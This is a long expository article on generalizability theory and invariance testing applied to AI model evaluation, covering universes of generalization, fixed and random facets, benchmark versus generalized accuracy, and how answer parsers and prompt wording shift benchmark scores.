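# Universes of generalization and invariance testing: checking whether a measurement holds across tasks, prompts and settings

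## What a score claims beyond the cases observed

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational and psychological measurement, studies how far a score holds beyond the particular questions, examiners and days that produced it. Invariance testing tests this in practice by changing one of those circumstances, measuring again and checking whether the result stays the same. Both developed around school examinations and psychological scales, where a teacher might judge how well a pupil writes from two essays written on the same day. Evaluators of AI systems make the same kind of inference when they put a few dozen questions to a model and report a percentage.

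*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Each agent was a language model plus software that let it run code and search the web. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the coding tool Codex, got 49 right, or 98 percent. From this the researchers concluded that leading agents can do the concrete calculations that research across theoretical physics calls for. That conclusion also covers problems, wordings and runs that were not part of the study.

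Support for this broader claim varies. The organizers invited experts they knew, and hard calculations with checkable answers are easier to find in some fields than others, so seven problems came from quantum field theory and two from particle physics. Each problem had one wording, and after the final runs an automated analysis found two prompts that did not fully specify the conventions for the answer. Each agent ran the suite once with web access and once without, although the same model can answer differently on another run. With web access, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 kept hitting its output limit on one problem and produced no valid answer, but it solved that problem without web access. These limits don't make the 98 percent wrong, but the figure alone doesn't show how much it would change with fifty other problems, or if the same fifty were run again.

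### Origins

Classical test theory splits an observed score into a "true" score and a single random error term. A pupil's mark may be too high because the topic suited her or because the examiner was lenient, and classical theory puts both errors into that one term. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) describes the newer theory of that name as a way to separate such sources of error.

The idea that a test is a sample is older than the theory. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote that a test has content validity when its items are a sample of a universe that interests the investigator. They wrote mainly about construct validity, which matters for attributes such as anxiety that no universe of items or outside criterion fully defines. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, quote Cronbach's late recollection that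 psychometricians paid almost no attention to the difference between sample and population before 1951. He credited Frederic Lord's 1955 work with getting them to think of test items, as well as people, as sampled.

Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) then recast reliability theory as a theory of how well one can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations. Shavelson and Webb, in *Generalizability Theory* (1981), consider that paper the first article on the subject, though Rajaratnam, Gleser and Cronbach had issued a technical report by July 1961. According to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020), most researchers date the theory's beginning to the 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, which gathered the work of the previous decade. Michael Kane, in *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982), asked the more basic question of why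 anyone should expect observations made under different conditions to agree. Researchers applied the theory to language models in 2025 and 2026.

### The vocabulary

An *observation* is one scored response, obtained under one set of conditions. In Brennan's teaching example, which measures writing proficiency, an observation is one student's essay on one prompt, marked by one rater. In Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), it is one AI system's answer to one benchmark question, scored from 0 to 5 by one language model acting as judge, on one run.

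The *object of measurement* is the thing that receives the score, such as Smith's student or Anand's system. A system is the AI model under test plus any prompt and software the evaluator counts as part of it, so Anand's 14 models and three prompt configurations make 42 systems. The choice of object affects what the results describe. Anand notes that earlier applications to language models took the test item as the object, so their results described the quality of annotations rather than the systems. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately second-language learners express themselves, treats the learner's response as the object and the language model as part of the measuring instrument.

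A *condition* is one circumstance of an observation, such as a particular essay prompt or judge. A *facet* is a set of conditions of the same kind. In Smith's case, the facets are essay prompts and raters; in Anand's, they are questions, judges and repeated runs. Facets can also extend beyond a single test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software wrapped around a model) to find out whether a model's position would stay the same when either changed.

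A facet distorts comparisons most when it interacts with the object, meaning that a change of condition affects some objects' scores more than others'. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59 percent of the variance, so how safe a model looked relative to others depended heavily on the benchmark. The physics scores include a smaller example. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat GLM 5.3 by 27 problems to 21 with web access but lost by 25 to 26 without it. With one run each, the reversal may be luck, and much of it comes from a sign error that GLM made early in a set of linked problems and carried through the rest.

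The *universe of generalization* is the full set of observations that the investigator wants the score to cover. Smith's universe includes every essay prompt and rater she would accept, most of which she will never use. She decides what belongs in it, and a colleague can decide differently. Smith may have in mind raters who are college instructors with a doctorate in English, while the colleague cares about high school teachers. That makes Smith's results no less sound, but the colleague may have little use for them. Lee and Harris state that no definition of a repetition is universally correct, so the investigator chooses one to suit the intended use of the scores.

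AI evaluators make the same choice, sometimes boldly. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used three families of prompt: a basic one, one that elicits step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates a system with retrieved documents. It treated them as a sample from a broader universe of commonly used strategies. Nobody has a list of such strategies to sample from at random, so generalizing from these three families to prompting in general depends on a judgment about how typical they are.

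The *universe score* is the average score the object would get over the whole universe of generalization. For Smith's student it is the mean mark over every acceptable prompt and rater, and for an AI system it is the mean over every question, judge and run the evaluator intends to cover. Nobody can observe it. It is an expected value over repetitions, not a hidden quantity of "real" ability, a reading that Lee and Harris call platonic and set aside. Redefining the repetitions therefore defines a different universe score. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has one universe score for well-posed physics calculations with checkable answers and would have another for physics research at large. Chandra and colleagues expect less of current agents in that broader research because, in their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard and have little taste in choosing new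 ones.

In a *G study* (for generalizability), the investigator deliberately varies the facets and estimates how much each one contributes to the variation in scores. Smith has a sample of students write essays on several prompts, and several raters mark every essay. In Brennan's invented figures, the variance from changes in students' relative standing between prompts is almost four times the variance from such changes between raters. A *D study* (for decision) is either a measurement used to make a decision or a projection of how precise a proposed design would be. In Smith's projections, adding prompts improves precision more than adding raters, and raters beyond the third add little. Anand's G study broke down the variation in 350,000 judgments, and the D-study projections that followed concerned how many questions and judges a benchmark needs to tell two systems apart.

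### Kane's argument

People who measure things mostly assume that two measurements of one thing should agree. Kane gives a reason, starting from how we state measurements. We assign the number to an object rather than to an observation. "The water is at 20 degrees" describes the water without specifying the thermometer, who read it or when. Similarly, a school report gives a pupil a 4 for writing without naming the essay topic, and a leaderboard gives a system 98 percent without identifying the run. Yet the evidence for each statement is an observation, which always involves a particular thermometer, topic or run.

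Someone who reports the water's temperature without the conditions of measurement is claiming that any other observation of the same water within the universe of generalization should give the same number, whichever thermometer is used. Kane calls the claim that results do not depend on a given facet, such as the thermometer, an *invariance law*. Anyone who reports a score assumes one such law for every facet the score generalizes over. These laws are empirical claims and can be false. An investigator can test one by observing the same object twice, with that facet changed, and comparing the results.

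If two thermometers in the same glass of water read 20 and 22 degrees, both readings fall within the universe, but the water cannot have two temperatures. One solution is to keep the glass as the object and treat the gap as *error*. The water then has a single temperature, the average over the universe, and each reading differs from it by some amount. This weakens the invariance law to the claim that readings agree within a margin, which the investigator has to estimate and judge tolerable for the purpose. Two degrees hardly matter in a bath but would spoil a chemist's measurement of a melting point.

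The other option is to accept both readings as exact and change the object being measured. Each small volume of water has its own temperature, and the thermometers touched different volumes, so 20 and 22 no longer conflict. But each number now covers only a few drops, so anyone who cares about the whole glass must measure in many places. Two thermometers held in the same few drops may still differ, and the investigator then faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

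On this account, when an investigator keeps an invariance law despite its failures, those failures are called "error". The same gap between scores can therefore be error or a real difference, depending on what the investigator chooses as the object of measurement. Chandra and colleagues treated gaps both ways in a single study. They scored each agent separately with and without web access, so Astra's 49 and 46 are results for two set-ups. Another evaluator might have pooled them as two readings of the same object. They treated differences between runs, however, as statistical uncertainty about a single accuracy.

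An investigator can call any failed invariance test error, but the size of the error still limits what the scores can support. Anand had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. The invariance law here is that the verdict does not depend on which answer comes first. It failed, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often in first position than in second. An evaluator may call that difference error, but it is larger than the median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. An evaluator who shows the answers in only one order could therefore mistake an effect of position for a better system.

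Thermometers came to be trusted in much this way. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the notion of temperature began with the fact that some things feel hotter than others. The mercury thermometer was worth attention at first because its readings roughly matched that feeling. But observers using it also agreed well with one another, and it gave similar melting points for different samples of the same material. Later the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then felt warmth, which first gave the word "temperature" its meaning, had become peripheral. In Kane's terms, an instrument for which more invariance laws held had displaced it.

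### Reliability and validity

A procedure can return the same number every time it is repeated, even if that number is far from the universe score. Kane uses *reliability* for agreement among repetitions of the procedure and *validity* for accuracy about the universe score.

The two differ because procedures hold some conditions fixed. An examination board may set the same essay topic for everyone, and an AI evaluator may use one prompt and one judge throughout, yet both make claims about writing or ability in general. Kane uses the term *standardization* for holding a facet at one condition while the claim still covers all of them. The observations that such a procedure can produce form a smaller set than the claim covers, called the *universe of allowable observations*. A pupil who sails will do well on an essay about sailing today and probably again next month. The second essay adds to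 the evidence of reliability but does not bring the estimate closer to her average over all topics.

The same holds when the raters are language models. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains, a given prompt and model reorder the responses in the same ways from run to run. Agreement between runs therefore supports generalization only to a universe containing that one prompt and model.

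Repeated scores sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to the judge. When Anand first had the judges repeat their scores, 99.8 percent of the repeats were byte-identical because the gateway relaying the requests had stored the first response and was returning copies. The measured variation between runs was zero. Lee and Harris give a milder example from school testing. An investigator wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order with different questions, possibly on another day, but reports coefficient alpha, a reliability statistic computed from a single sitting. One sitting contains no variation between days, so the coefficient omits that source of error and is probably too high.

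Not all writers separate reliability from validity where Kane does. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser treated the whole step from observation to universe as a matter of reliability, and Brennan calls the theory's coefficients "reliability-like". Other writers use "validity" more broadly than Kane, to include whether a test measures the intended attribute. Suppose every problem in a mathematics test, and in the universe behind it, is set in a dense paragraph of prose. The test may estimate its universe score very accurately, yet able mathematicians who read slowly may still score poorly. Lee and Harris class the influence of verbal skill on a mathematics score as a threat to validity that rarely enters reliability estimates. This influence would count against the test's validity in Kane's sense only if the universe of generalization also contained problems written in plain symbols.

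## Stating which observations the score is meant to cover

Someone has to decide, preferably before collecting any data, whether the mathematics test's universe includes problems in plain symbols. An evaluator who has already seen the results can choose the universe that makes them look best. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Baumann and colleagues that shows how much such choices can change results. In research that uses language models to label texts, they found that an analyst who picked the model and prompt to reach a desired conclusion could reverse the direction of 68 percent of the statistically significant effects.

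Kane defines a universe with structural rules and selection rules. Structural rules specify what makes up one observation and which combinations of conditions can occur, while selection rules specify which conditions of a facet belong to the universe. In Brennan's example, Smith's structural rule is that any rater may mark an essay on any prompt, and her selection rule is that raters must be college instructors with a doctorate.

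### The object of measurement

Suppose a company tests four chatbots with the same three prompts. If the object of measurement is the chatbot, prompts are a facet, and a chatbot that does well with only one of them gets a middling score. If the object is a chatbot with a particular prompt, there are twelve objects, and a difference between two prompts counts as real instead of as error. The second choice suits a buyer who will write one prompt and keep it, but it is a poor fit for claims about the general public, since people will write their own prompts.

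An item can also be the object of measurement, usually when the language model is the measuring instrument. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treated combinations of an item and an observation as the objects, and the language model and the prompt as facets. A high reliability coefficient in such a study means that different models and prompts tend to rank the objects in the same order, not that one model is better than another.

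### Facets and their admissible conditions

A facet belongs in the universe if finding that the result changes with that facet would count against the claim. The table applies this test to ten facets that come up in AI evaluation.

| Facet | A claim that needs it in the universe | A claim that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The system answers questions about drug interactions correctly. | The system got 180 of these 200 questions right. |
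| Task types | The system is good at legal work. | The system sorts contract clauses into the right categories. |
| Wording | Nurses get correct answers when they ask in their own words. | The hospital's standard request form gets correct answers. |
| Answer format | The system knows anatomy. | The system can pass the official multiple-choice anatomy paper. |
| Language | The system serves all of a clinic's patients, some of whom write in Vietnamese. | The system serves the clinic's English-speaking patients. |
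| Repeated runs | A user who asks once can rely on the answer. | The system has found a correct proof of this theorem. |
| Judges | The system writes better summaries than its rival. | This panel of three judges prefers the system's summaries. |
| Agent software | The model can repair faults in large programs. | The model can repair them when it runs in this company's coding tool. |
| Model version and date | The product will still refuse dangerous requests next year. | The version of 1 June refused them in June. |
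| Setting | Doctors make fewer mistakes on the ward with the system's help. | The system answers written case questions correctly. |

Claims in the right-hand column can be strong. A correct proof, for example, stays correct even if the system fails on its next ten attempts. But an evaluator who publishes the left-hand claim with evidence only for the right-hand one has added a facet to the claim without testing it.

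Deciding which conditions to include in each facet takes more thought than listing the facets. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls the choice of admissible prompts substantive rather than technical, because a paraphrase that adds a marking criterion is a different instrument. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. The tutorial lets the requested type of output differ between its prompts, on the view that this is unrelated to what the rating measures, but Messing holds answer format constant because a new format can change how software reads the answer, or even what the question tests.

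The format of a question can substantially affect a model's score. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Compared with lowercase option labels, uppercase letters raised accuracy by 6 percentage points and numbers raised it by 5. Double brackets around the labels lowered it by 6. A claim that a model understands pictures is presumably meant to cover all of these formats. Listing format as its own facet is safer than including it under "wording", where two evaluators may treat it differently without saying so.

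Agent scaffolds raise a similar problem. Messing, who calls them harnesses, counts different scaffolds as prompt variants, whereas *Safety Under Scaffolding* treats them as a separate facet. A scaffold changes more than the wording, so if one gives the model a search tool and another doesn't, pooling them with paraphrases makes it hard to tell whether a drop in the score came from the phrasing or the missing tool.

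Anand first assembled nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, an older one and a copy of another judge run through a different provider. Anand later made the six current-generation judges the primary universe, reasoning that nobody would use the other three for real work. This selection rule is usable, and it affects how reliable a benchmark appears. Anand found no published work that states its judge universe.

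Companies update proprietary models without notice, so a model can change during a study. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* therefore advises researchers to record version identifiers and access dates and to keep the raw outputs. Without those records, someone who repeats the test later and gets a lower score can't tell whether the first result was luck or the model has changed.

Setting is the facet that benchmarks most often leave out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study specify the people, task, organizational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold, and what further evidence would extend them. The threats it lists include short, artificial tasks and settings of use that differ radically from the study's. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft government guidance, reports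 preliminary findings from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. These findings are consistent with a growing number of field reports that agents perform worse in actual use than on benchmarks. An evaluator with only benchmark data should therefore specify the test environment when defining the universe and treat any claim about actual use as extrapolation.

### Random and fixed facets

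A facet is *random* if the conditions in the study stand for others that the claim also covers. It is *fixed* if the claim covers only the conditions that every repetition of the measurement would use. An analyst can treat a facet either way with the same data, and the choice changes the reliability figure.

Brennan gives an example with three essay prompts and two raters. The variance of students' universe scores is 0.25. Differences in how students rank from prompt to prompt add 0.05 to the variance of their average marks, differences from rater to rater add 0.02, and a residual adds 0.02. Smith wants to generalize to other prompts and raters, so she counts all three as error, for a total of 0.09. Her generalizability coefficient, which is universe-score variance divided by the sum of that variance and error, is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

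Her colleague Jones would use the same three prompts every time. A student's particular strength on those prompts is then part of what Jones wants to measure, so the 0.05 moves from error to universe-score variance. The coefficient becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88. The test and raters are no better than before, and the coefficient is higher only because Jones makes no claim about other prompts.

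*How many prompts, models, and runs?* repeats the exercise with simulated ratings from three language models and four prompts. The coefficient is 0.93 when the models are treated as random and 0.98 when they are treated as fixed. The higher figure describes only this panel's judgments, and the tutorial recommends that authors state which claim they are making.

Brennan also explains why an investigator can't fix every facet. If they were all fixed, each repetition would use identical conditions, so there would be nothing to generalize over and all error would be zero by definition, even though no real procedure is that precise.

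Researchers comparing AI systems usually treat the questions as random and the systems as fixed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this because readers want to know about the named models, while the questions matter mostly as examples. Messing treats items and prompts as random and judge models as fixed, because researchers usually choose a judge deliberately and do not seek to generalize to a population of models. Messing also treats temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, as fixed, likening it to the dose of a drug.

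An analysis can allow for too little variation or too much. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic, describes the first mistake, which Clark named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Psychologists would test people on a handful of words, analyse the data as if no other words existed, and then draw conclusions about language in general. Some of those findings were due to the particular words tested. Messing's intervals, by contrast, include the uncertainty of moving to new judges and temperatures, so they are too wide for a claim about one fixed panel, where they contain the right value 99 to 100 percent of the time instead of the intended 95.

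An evaluator may collect data under a single condition whether a facet is fixed or standardized, but the two differ in what the score is meant to cover. If a test uses only English, language is fixed when the score is meant to cover only English. Language is standardized when the score is meant to cover all of a clinic's patients, whatever they speak, and the results then contain no information about the error caused by testing only in English.

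### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the same distinction to benchmark questions in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The publication defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those. In the terms of generalizability theory, items are fixed for benchmark accuracy and random for generalized accuracy.

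A hypothetical example shows why generalized accuracy has the wider interval. Suppose a system taking a 200-question benchmark always gets 140 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and answers the other 20 correctly half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent, and single runs vary around that figure only because of the 20 unstable questions. Each of these has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the variance of the overall score is 20 × 0.25 / 200², or 0.000125. The standard error is the square root of that, about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is about 2.2 points either side. Averaging ten runs narrows it to about 0.7 points either side.

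For generalized accuracy, the 200 questions are themselves a sample, and another 200 might include more questions that this system always gets wrong. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is now 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval of 6.0 points either side. Averaging ten runs narrows the interval only to 5.6 points either side, because it reduces random variation on the 20 unstable questions but not the variation from the choice of questions.

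Many evaluators report one accuracy figure without saying whether it means accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or on the wider set of similar questions (generalized accuracy). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares alternatives with the usual formula for the standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals are much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Two models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model beat a rival on the benchmark, but the results wouldn't settle whether it is better at such questions in general.

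Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They calculated simple averages and also used *generalized linear mixed models*. Such a model typically expresses the chance of a correct answer in terms of the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and it treats the difficulties as random draws. The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals.

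The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, as NIST acknowledges, though it adds that the models offer some ways to check them. The standard models assume that question difficulties are independent draws from one bell-shaped distribution, and that answers to a question are independent once its difficulty is known. Messing's related model assumes that prompt variants are interchangeable, that effects add together with interactions between at most two facets, and that the random effects are independent with an average of zero. Real benchmarks can violate these assumptions. For example, ten questions about one passage are not independent draws, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* adds a random effect for such clusters. That paper's first mixed model showed how much the results depend on specifying the random effects correctly.

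Mixed models also separate two kinds of inconsistency that an average does not show. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which tests whether models can tell if an argument is logically valid. The language models were more consistent on any one question in "Penguins in a Table" than in "Formal Fallacies", but their performance varied more between questions.

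At one extreme, a system always solves the same 83 of 100 questions. At the other, it has an 83 percent chance of solving each one. In the first case, we learn nothing new by rerunning the test, but new questions could change the score considerably. In the second, new questions of the same kind would not change the expected score, but a user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. The penguin results are closer to the first case than the fallacy results are, so a claim about reading tables needs a careful rule for selecting items, and a claim about judging arguments needs to include repeated runs in its universe of generalization.

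NIST found that the difficulty labels GPQA-Diamond's question writers gave their questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. An evaluator who used these labels to select a universe of "expert-level" questions would not necessarily get questions that are hard for AI. NIST suggests that people and models may find different things difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

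### A universe statement for a medical test

Imagine a group of hospitals that wants to offer discharged patients an AI assistant for questions about their medicines. Before testing it, the group writes:

> The score applies to model M, in the version of 1 September 2026, with our system prompt and the search tool for our medicines handbook. A change to any of these makes a new system. An observation is one answer to one question, in one wording and on one run, which one judge marks as correct or incorrect. Any judge may mark any answer. Questions, wordings, runs and judges are random. A question can be anything an adult might ask, after leaving one of our four hospitals, about the dose, timing, side effects or interactions of a prescribed medicine, if the handbook contains the answer. Each kind of question counts in proportion to how often patients ask it on our telephone line. Questions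 about children, pregnancy and emergencies are excluded. A wording can be any message a patient might type that leaves the medical facts unchanged, including one with spelling mistakes. A run can be any new conversation at our usual settings. A judge can be any of our pharmacists with three years' practice who uses the attached marking guide. Language is fixed at English, the answer format at free text, and the task at a single question without follow-up. The dates are 1 October to 31 December 2026. The setting is a test environment, so the score does not cover what patients do after they read an answer.

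The statement includes proportions because the universe score is an average. If an assistant is excellent on timing questions and poor on interaction questions, its average depends on how common each kind is. The statement leaves out the number of test questions because that is a matter of precision. The test also doesn't have to sample everything the statement covers. If staff type all the questions in tidy English, they have standardized the wording and still need some evidence about misspelled messages.

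Suppose the group had written only that it would measure "the assistant's accuracy on medical questions", and the result is 91 percent. A nurse then reports that the assistant got an infant's paracetamol dose wrong. With the short statement, critics can count this error against the score, and the developer can reply that the test was never about infants. With the full statement, the case is outside the universe, and the hospital knows it has no evidence about children. If a pharmacist then finds only 78 percent accuracy on messages with misspelled drug names, that result counts against the claim, and the developer can't dismiss the questions as unfair because the full statement includes them.

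In November the supplier updates the model, and a second team gets 86 percent. The short version leaves open whether this is a failed replication or a fair test of something new. Under the full statement, the updated model is a new system, so the result is not a failed replication. The developer may also complain that the pharmacists marked too strictly and offer a language model's verdict of 94 percent instead. Under the full statement, that verdict matters only if it is a good estimate of what pharmacists with the marking guide would decide.

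Some cases remain unclear. If a patient asks whether a herbal tea is safe with a blood thinner, and the handbook mentions only one of the tea's five ingredients, two sensible pharmacists could disagree about whether the handbook "contains the answer".

### Conditions that nobody drew at random

Jane Loevinger and William Rozeboom, psychologists who wrote about test theory in the 1960s, objected that universes in measurement are fuzzy and that investigators almost never draw conditions from them at random. Random sampling normally needs a list of the population, or at least a rule for generating its members. No such list exists for questions about medicines or for prompting strategies, and the questions people write reflect what occurs to them.

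McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends universes of items as the foundation of test theory but concedes that writing items is not like sampling people from a population. McDonald conjectures that item writers commonly write their best items first, so later items match them less well and belong to the universe less clearly. Some universes also run out of items. A test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies cannot have a tenth question, but this causes little trouble because an examiner can ask all nine and treat the items as fixed. It is harder to deal with a universe that clearly extends beyond the test but offers no way to sample from it.

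Most AI benchmarks do not sample their items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1 percent used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0 percent used only random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A larger sample of these questions would still leave out awkward numbers.

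Kane replies that the rest of science has the same problem. Chemists don't pick their thermometers at random from a list of all thermometers, and few scientific terms are precisely defined. An investigator needs a description clear enough to settle most cases. The generalization is an invariance law, so anyone who doubts it can test it under a condition that was left out. For example, someone who doubts that a score on the AIME questions generalizes can change the numbers in them and test again.

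This is a good answer to the objection about fuzziness. The herbal tea is a marginal case, and the hospital can settle it by adding a sentence to its rule. The reply is weaker as an answer to the lack of random sampling. It justifies trying to generalize and shows how to discover mistakes, but a 95 percent interval still assumes random draws. NIST's interval for generalized accuracy accounts for chance in which similar questions ended up in a benchmark, but not for a habit that all the question writers shared. The phrase "similar to those in the benchmark" also defines the universe in terms of the sample, which makes it hard to say what the benchmark has missed.

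*Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024) quotes the statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey, who compare inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. Statistics can take a geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly only as far as the island, which stands for conclusions about that race. Extending those conclusions to the whole species, or to all fruit flies, is often wise, but it depends on knowledge of flies rather than on sample size.

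If the hospital group draws its 200 questions at random from last year's telephone log, statistical inference can extend the result to the whole log. Extending it further, from last year's callers to people typing messages this autumn, depends on what the pharmacists know about their patients and on tests that vary the wording. If the staff make up the 200 questions themselves, the interval describes only questions that this staff would tend to write, and any broader claim needs other evidence.

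## Choosing which conditions to vary and building the variants

The hospital group's universe contains more questions, wordings, runs and pharmacists than anyone could test. In such cases, Kane advises starting with the facets most suspected of large effects. Even one easy test of a likely threat can overturn a claim, whereas a claim gains little support from passing many tests of unlikely ones. If the group is choosing between assistants, it should first test facets that may interact with the assistant, because those can change the ranking.

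Some of the largest changes in language models' scores have come from the software that cuts off and reads their answers. Judges' instructions and damaged or oddly formatted questions can also have large effects. Careful rewording of a clear question usually matters less.

### The software that reads the answers

An evaluator with thousands of answers to score usually writes a *parser*, a program that searches a model's output for the answer, such as a letter after the word "Answer". If the parser finds nothing, the answer counts as wrong, even when a human reader would mark it right.

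*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. One benchmark cut off every output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before it reaches an answer, so its outputs were empty. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before parsing raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Few effects were that large. Changing the parser altered the scores of eight of the ten models, by as much as 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3.

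Strong recent models still lose points this way. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes a linguistic reasoning competition whose scoring software matches answers to the key by position, so one missing line can make later correct answers count as wrong. Light repairs to the format raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and didn't change the scores of models with clean output.

A parser can also fail more often under one condition than another, which looks like a failure of invariance. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) examined the effect of putting worked examples in the prompt. Its original parser could not read 19.5 percent of outputs with no examples and 76 percent with five. With five examples, Llama 3.3 70B seemed to do far worse on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Parsing errors accounted for about 0.53 points of the drop, and a real decline for about 0.27.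 Parser failure rates can also differ greatly between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 97.6 percent of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but on practically none of the answers from the 9B version.

Testing a parser takes little compute because it reuses stored outputs, which Berriche and colleagues call *re-scoring*. Only the way the software reads the outputs changes, so any change in the score must come from the software. A new prompt or length limit requires *re-generation*, and new outputs may also differ by chance.

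### Wording and format of the question

Two 2024 studies did much to establish prompt wording as a concern. Sclar and colleagues showed that capitalization, spacing and separators could change a model's performance substantially, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that performance also differed greatly between versions of the same instruction. Most of the early work tested smaller open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

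Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, extended such tests to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, alongside six open-weight models. They altered benchmark questions in four ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged:

- word-level errors, such as typing mistakes, split words and extra spaces;
- padding, meaning five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text;
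- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
- paraphrases.

The table gives the falls in accuracy for four of the models, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
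| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of about 21 percent, is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with padded prompts. Each figure in the table is the fall under the worst variant of its kind, so the fall under a typical variant is smaller. The default typing-error setting gives every word a 50 percent chance of an error, so it produces more errors than most people make. An evaluator has to decide whether such prompts belong to the universe, given that many patients misspell the names of their medicines but few put five quotation marks before a question.

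Average falls don't show how often individual answers change, so Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of each model's right-or-wrong results into two parts:

total variance = variance between items' average scores + average variance within items

The within-item part of the variance comes from questions that a model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in ten wordings each. It gets 60 right in every wording, 20 wrong in every wording, and 20 right in half of them. Its accuracy is 70 percent, and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each question in the last group has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the within-item part is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 24 percent of the total. The model could still score exactly 70 percent in every wording if it missed a different 10 of those 20 questions each time.

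In *Brittlebench*, the within-item share was roughly half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The paper ran each prompt only once, so these shares include any variation that repeating the same prompt would have produced. It therefore treats them as upper bounds on the effect of the alterations.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the usual mechanical scoring method takes the option the model rates as most probable. With that method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model compared the written answers with the key instead, the standard deviation was 0.5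 points. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the models keep the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose mechanical scorer could recognize equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, reached a similar conclusion by giving four older open-weight models the same questions in five formats. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst format ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B to 76.3 points for Phi-4. When the prompt required JSON, Phi-4 usually wrapped its answer in code-block marks. The parser could read only 2.8 percent of those outputs, and the measured accuracy was 0.7 percent.

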